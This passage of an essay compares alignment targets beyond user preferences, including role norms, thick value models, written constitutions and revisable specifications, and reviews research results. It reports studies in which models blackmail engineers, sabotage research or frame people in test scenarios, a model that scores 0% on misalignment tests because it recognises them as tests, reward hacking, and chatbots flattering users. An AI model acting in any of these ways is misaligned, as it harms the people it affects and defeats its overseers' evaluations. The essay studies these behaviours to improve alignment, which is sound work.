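The question matters more when judgments about what people would enjoy differ from judgments about what a system should do. Suppose a developer asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can reproduce copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. The developer still doesn't know whether the chatbot should do it, and could give the copyright holders a veto. Similarly, a developer who wants to know whether a joke is harmful might give more weight to the views of the people it is about.

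The proposed norms for a general-purpose assistant are those of a good human assistant. The AI wouldn't assume it knows what the user wants. It would respect the user's deeper values as well as their immediate requests, and let those values change without steering them. It would also refuse to harm other people on the user's behalf. If the user had to choose between accounting and skydiving, it would help them understand both careers and leave the decision to them, whereas a system that maximises a preference score would recommend whichever career scored slightly higher.

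Roles handle flattery better than a quantilizer does, because they give the chatbot a standard besides whether the user liked the reply. But people use the same chatbot in several roles. A friend might reasonably wait until the morning after a rejection to mention the weak ending, and the novelist may not have said whether they want a friend or an editor. The chatbot could ask, and most people would find that question much easier than "How do you weigh honesty against kindness?"

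People also disagree about what a role requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* offers several replies. Where people haven't agreed on norms, systems could follow the ones they would agree on. Where a system affects almost nobody except its user, people don't need to agree, because each can use a different system. People should also find it easier to agree on some norms than on a ranking of every possible outcome.

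The second reply is the most convincing and covers much of what the novelist wants. The first has the same problem as idealised preferences, since a designer has to guess the result of a negotiation that never took place. Real agreement isn't always a good guide either. A system that had learned the norms for secretaries in 1950 would have learned much that few people would defend now, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* itself says that many social norms are oppressive.

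### Recording the reasons

A preference ranking can show that someone puts their career ahead of their relationships, but not whether they do so out of ambition or because their family expects it. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that systems should use "thick models of value", which record what a value is for and how it relates to others. Such a model might record that someone cares about honesty because it lets people trust each other, or about their health because they want to be there for their children.

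They compare this to grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without determining what anyone says. A good model should separate values from passing tastes and addictions, represent values that people hold collectively, and help a system decide what to do in new situations.

Suppose the novelist's record has two entries: they want praise after a rejection, to help them keep writing, and frankness on working days, to improve the book. Past choices alone would show a chatbot only that the novelist picked praise on some days and criticism on others. If it also had the reasons, it could suggest a small, enjoyable piece of work for the next morning, even if nobody had rated that reply before. This might keep the novelist writing without any pretence that the ending is good.

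Edelman and colleagues also think changing the AI system won't be enough if the company around it still measures the wrong thing. A user's wish for connection becomes an engagement figure for the system that recommends posts, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for investors. A model that has learned exactly what its developer wants can still serve users badly if the developer wants more daily users or higher revenue.

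Edelman and colleagues' criticism of preference models causes some trouble for their own proposal. Economists have tried to fix these models by leaving out choices that people made while addicted or badly informed. Edelman and colleagues reply that economists can't identify those choices from preferences alone, so they must be using some other standard. They are right, but whoever designs a thick model also has to decide whether the novelist's love of praise is a value or a craving. Edelman and colleagues would rather make such assumptions openly than pretend that using preferences avoids them. That is an improvement, though it doesn't help a designer who isn't sure which assumption to make.

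The reasons people give could also be wrong. People who enjoy hearing that they are right may sincerely report that they want to feel understood, and a system would then record a more admirable reason than the real one. There is little evidence yet about how often this would happen, because few thick models have been built.

### Putting the principles in writing

Developers already use a simpler method, which is to describe in ordinary language how a model should behave. Anthropic does this in Claude's constitution, and OpenAI does it in its Model Spec. A language model can apply such principles to cases their authors never thought of, and anyone who can read can object to the principles.

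Critics think principles written in ordinary language leave too much open to interpretation. Edelman and colleagues give the example of an AI moderator that bans members of a minority for reclaiming a slur. They predict that developers will have to keep patching vague principles as new cases come up. Principles can also conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do in Spizzirri's example.

Giving reasons should help with the first problem. A bare rule against a word applies to everyone who uses it. If the rule includes the reason, that people use the word to demean others, a model has grounds to treat the word differently when the people it demeans use it themselves. Reasons help less with conflict, since there can be excellent reasons for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

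Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tested whether models behave better when their training includes reasons. They used fictional scenarios in which a model could get what it wanted by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved. (A token is roughly three quarters of a word.)

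| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 30 million tokens of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples, with more discussion of ethics and values | About 3% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing dilemmas | 1% or less |

The second and third rows both show an AI behaving well, so copying good behaviour can't explain the whole difference. The advice examples are more striking because the AI in them isn't tempted at all. A person asks about reaching a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and Claude explains what they should do. Claude wrote each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When Kutasov and colleagues left out the rewriting, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

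In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. By contrast, training on scenarios that closely resembled the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

This is good evidence that the content of the examples matters, but weaker evidence that the reasons do. Rewriting an answer can make it clearer and wiser in several ways at once. The researchers got the better examples in the third row partly by instructing the model to be open, follow established rules and leave final decisions to people, so the examples may have differed in more than their explanations.

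We also can't learn much about contested values from the experiment, because almost everyone already agrees that an AI shouldn't blackmail engineers. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack rewards in training that encourages it. A constitution that explains why cheating is wrong may have little effect if training keeps rewarding cheating.

### How far do the lessons carry?

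Other researchers are less optimistic about this kind of training. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for an Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This fits one of Kutasov and colleagues' own results, that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

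OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a more direct challenge. The researchers trained a model on documents about either well-behaved or badly behaved AI. Documents about badly behaved AI made the model worse on tests that closely resembled them, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic tests, the choice of documents made little difference.

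Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents survived further training. However, that training was itself meant to make the model less harmful, while OpenAI used general training in reasoning. This may explain why the results differed. If so, OpenAI's result probably matters more to developers, because most training at a large company is meant to make models more capable.

Scores near zero also call for some caution. According to the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's misalignment tests because it recognised them as tests. Kutasov and colleagues mostly used models that had finished their basic training before the blackmail scenario became public. Those models couldn't have read about the scenario, but they could still have guessed that it was a test.

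These findings conflict less than they seem to. Lindsey claims that alignment training often generalises poorly, and Kutasov and colleagues found this for the most obvious kind of training, but they also found one kind that did better. It is reasonable to conclude that written reasons can help, though nobody yet knows when the help will last.

### Leaving room for revision

A constitution can also go out of date. Spizzirri argues that any fixed specification will eventually fail because of three problems that make each other worse. Two of them are the conflict between values that Berlin described and David Hume's point that we can't work out what ought to happen from facts alone. A rating is a fact about what someone picked, and they may have picked it out of deep conviction, on a whim, or to influence the AI's later behaviour.

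The third problem is that AI changes the world its specification describes. Suppose a developer tells an assistant to get the user's consent before doing anything important. After a year of friendly conversations, the user may trust the assistant enough to agree to things they would once have refused. The assistant still follows the rule, but the rule no longer protects what the developer meant it to protect.

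Spizzirri says the usual remedies interfere with each other. A developer can collect more ratings to learn what people value, but if people's values conflict, the extra ratings will conflict too. The developer can track several values separately, but the meaning of those values may change as people get used to AI. New ratings won't fully fix that if the questions still use the old meanings.

Spizzirri argues that a specification becomes a trap only when it stops changing in response to whatever it governs, so the argument doesn't require developers to stop writing specifications. A fixed specification is often good enough for a limited tool that people monitor, but it becomes dangerous in a system that acts independently. Spizzirri acknowledges that we don't yet know whether anyone can build a system that keeps its values open to change in the right way.

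The GPT-4o update shows why openness alone isn't enough. OpenAI made the harmful revision partly in response to user feedback, then repaired it by relying partly on its written principles, which users' ratings couldn't change. The consent example raises a similar worry, because an assistant that has won people's trust will easily get their approval for changes to its own rules.

A developer who wants an open specification therefore has to say who can revise it and what counts as a good reason to do so. Companies can keep a model fixed while people use it and revise the specification before training the next one. That is slower than what Spizzirri has in mind, but it gives people time to notice that a popular change was a mistake.

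### The proposals compared

The table compares how the proposals would handle the main problems behind the failures. Most entries are predictions, because researchers have tested few of these methods on flattery.

| Proposal | Omission | Rater error | Flattery | Context | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the reward | Avoids unfamiliar options or asks | Allows for random mistakes | Weak if users ask for it | Can ask what has changed | Assumes one true reward |
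| Quantilizers | Limit rare harms | Limit how far a system exploits mistakes | Weak, since people flatter too | Copy how people adapt | Offer no answer |
| Role norms | Fill gaps with the duties of the role | Give raters a clearer question | Strong if the role is clear | Strong, but roles can overlap | Leave hard personal choices to the user |
| Structured values | Use reasons to fill gaps | Could separate slips from values | Depends on what counts as a craving | Record when a value applies | Make conflicts visible |
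| Written principles | Extend to new cases by analogy | Provide a check on ratings | Can prohibit it | Need judgment to apply | Often restate the conflict |
| Open specifications | Add what people missed | Allow later correction | Risky if approval drives revision | Change with circumstances | Allow people to revisit a compromise |

A developer could combine several of these approaches. A chatbot might follow written norms for its role, ask when unsure, and avoid extreme replies, while its developer revises the norms every few months. The combination would still have two problems that all the approaches share.

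### Every target still needs a measurement

No training program can measure whether a reply is what a good editor would say, so a developer has to ask people, or another model, and train on their answers. If the target is "respects the user's values", a model may learn to mention the user's values in every reply. The new target is then another proxy, and it also tends to fail when a system optimises it hard.

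Models have already begun to interpret written principles. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiment, Claude drafted and rewrote the advice, so the examples reflected Claude's reading of the constitution. Smart and colleagues describe a wider trend of replacing human raters with models because people are slow, expensive or unreliable. Anthropic calls the tests in its work on automating alignment research "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

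Someone who thinks the failures were engineering problems can fairly object that measurement is still inexact with the new target, and that better measurement would have helped with the old one too. This objection is strong in cases like CoastRunners and the Pokémon program, where a better proxy was enough.

It is weaker when the measurement is accurate and people still object to the result, as they might if raters really do prefer flattery. The ratings alone can't show that this preference is a mistake. A developer needs a separate target, such as good editing, to judge when the proxy has gone wrong.

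### Someone has to choose

The other shared problem is that somebody has to decide what the norms, values or principles are. At the moment a few companies make most of these decisions, and most of their chatbots' users had no say. This is the best argument for keeping preferences, because developers who learn from ratings can at least discover that users disagree with them. Developers who override the ratings in the name of good editing may just be imposing their own taste, as Cheng and colleagues may have done when they treated apologies as a good outcome.

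Learning from preferences doesn't avoid the choice, though. Somebody decides whom to ask, what to ask them, and how to combine their answers. Only 29 of the 94 papers that Smart and colleagues read gave the number of raters, which was usually under 100. One of the four papers they started from openly says that its method aligned GPT-3 with the preferences of a specific group, mostly OpenAI's labellers and researchers. Its readers could easily mistake these for the preferences of humanity.

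For narrow tasks, there is little reason to give up preferences as the target. For a chatbot that people consult about their novels, quarrels and careers, role norms look like the best replacement, because they give it a reason not to flatter users and still leave most decisions to them. The norms should be in writing so that people outside the company can argue with them, and users should be able to choose between roles.

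A developer can test fairly cheaply whether the change is worth making. They could show raters pairs of replies and ask which one they like more, then show the same raters the same pairs on another day and ask which one a good editor would give. If the answers nearly always match, the new target will change very little. If they often differ, the developer has found replies that people enjoy but don't think they should get, and can ask the raters which of their two answers the chatbot should follow.
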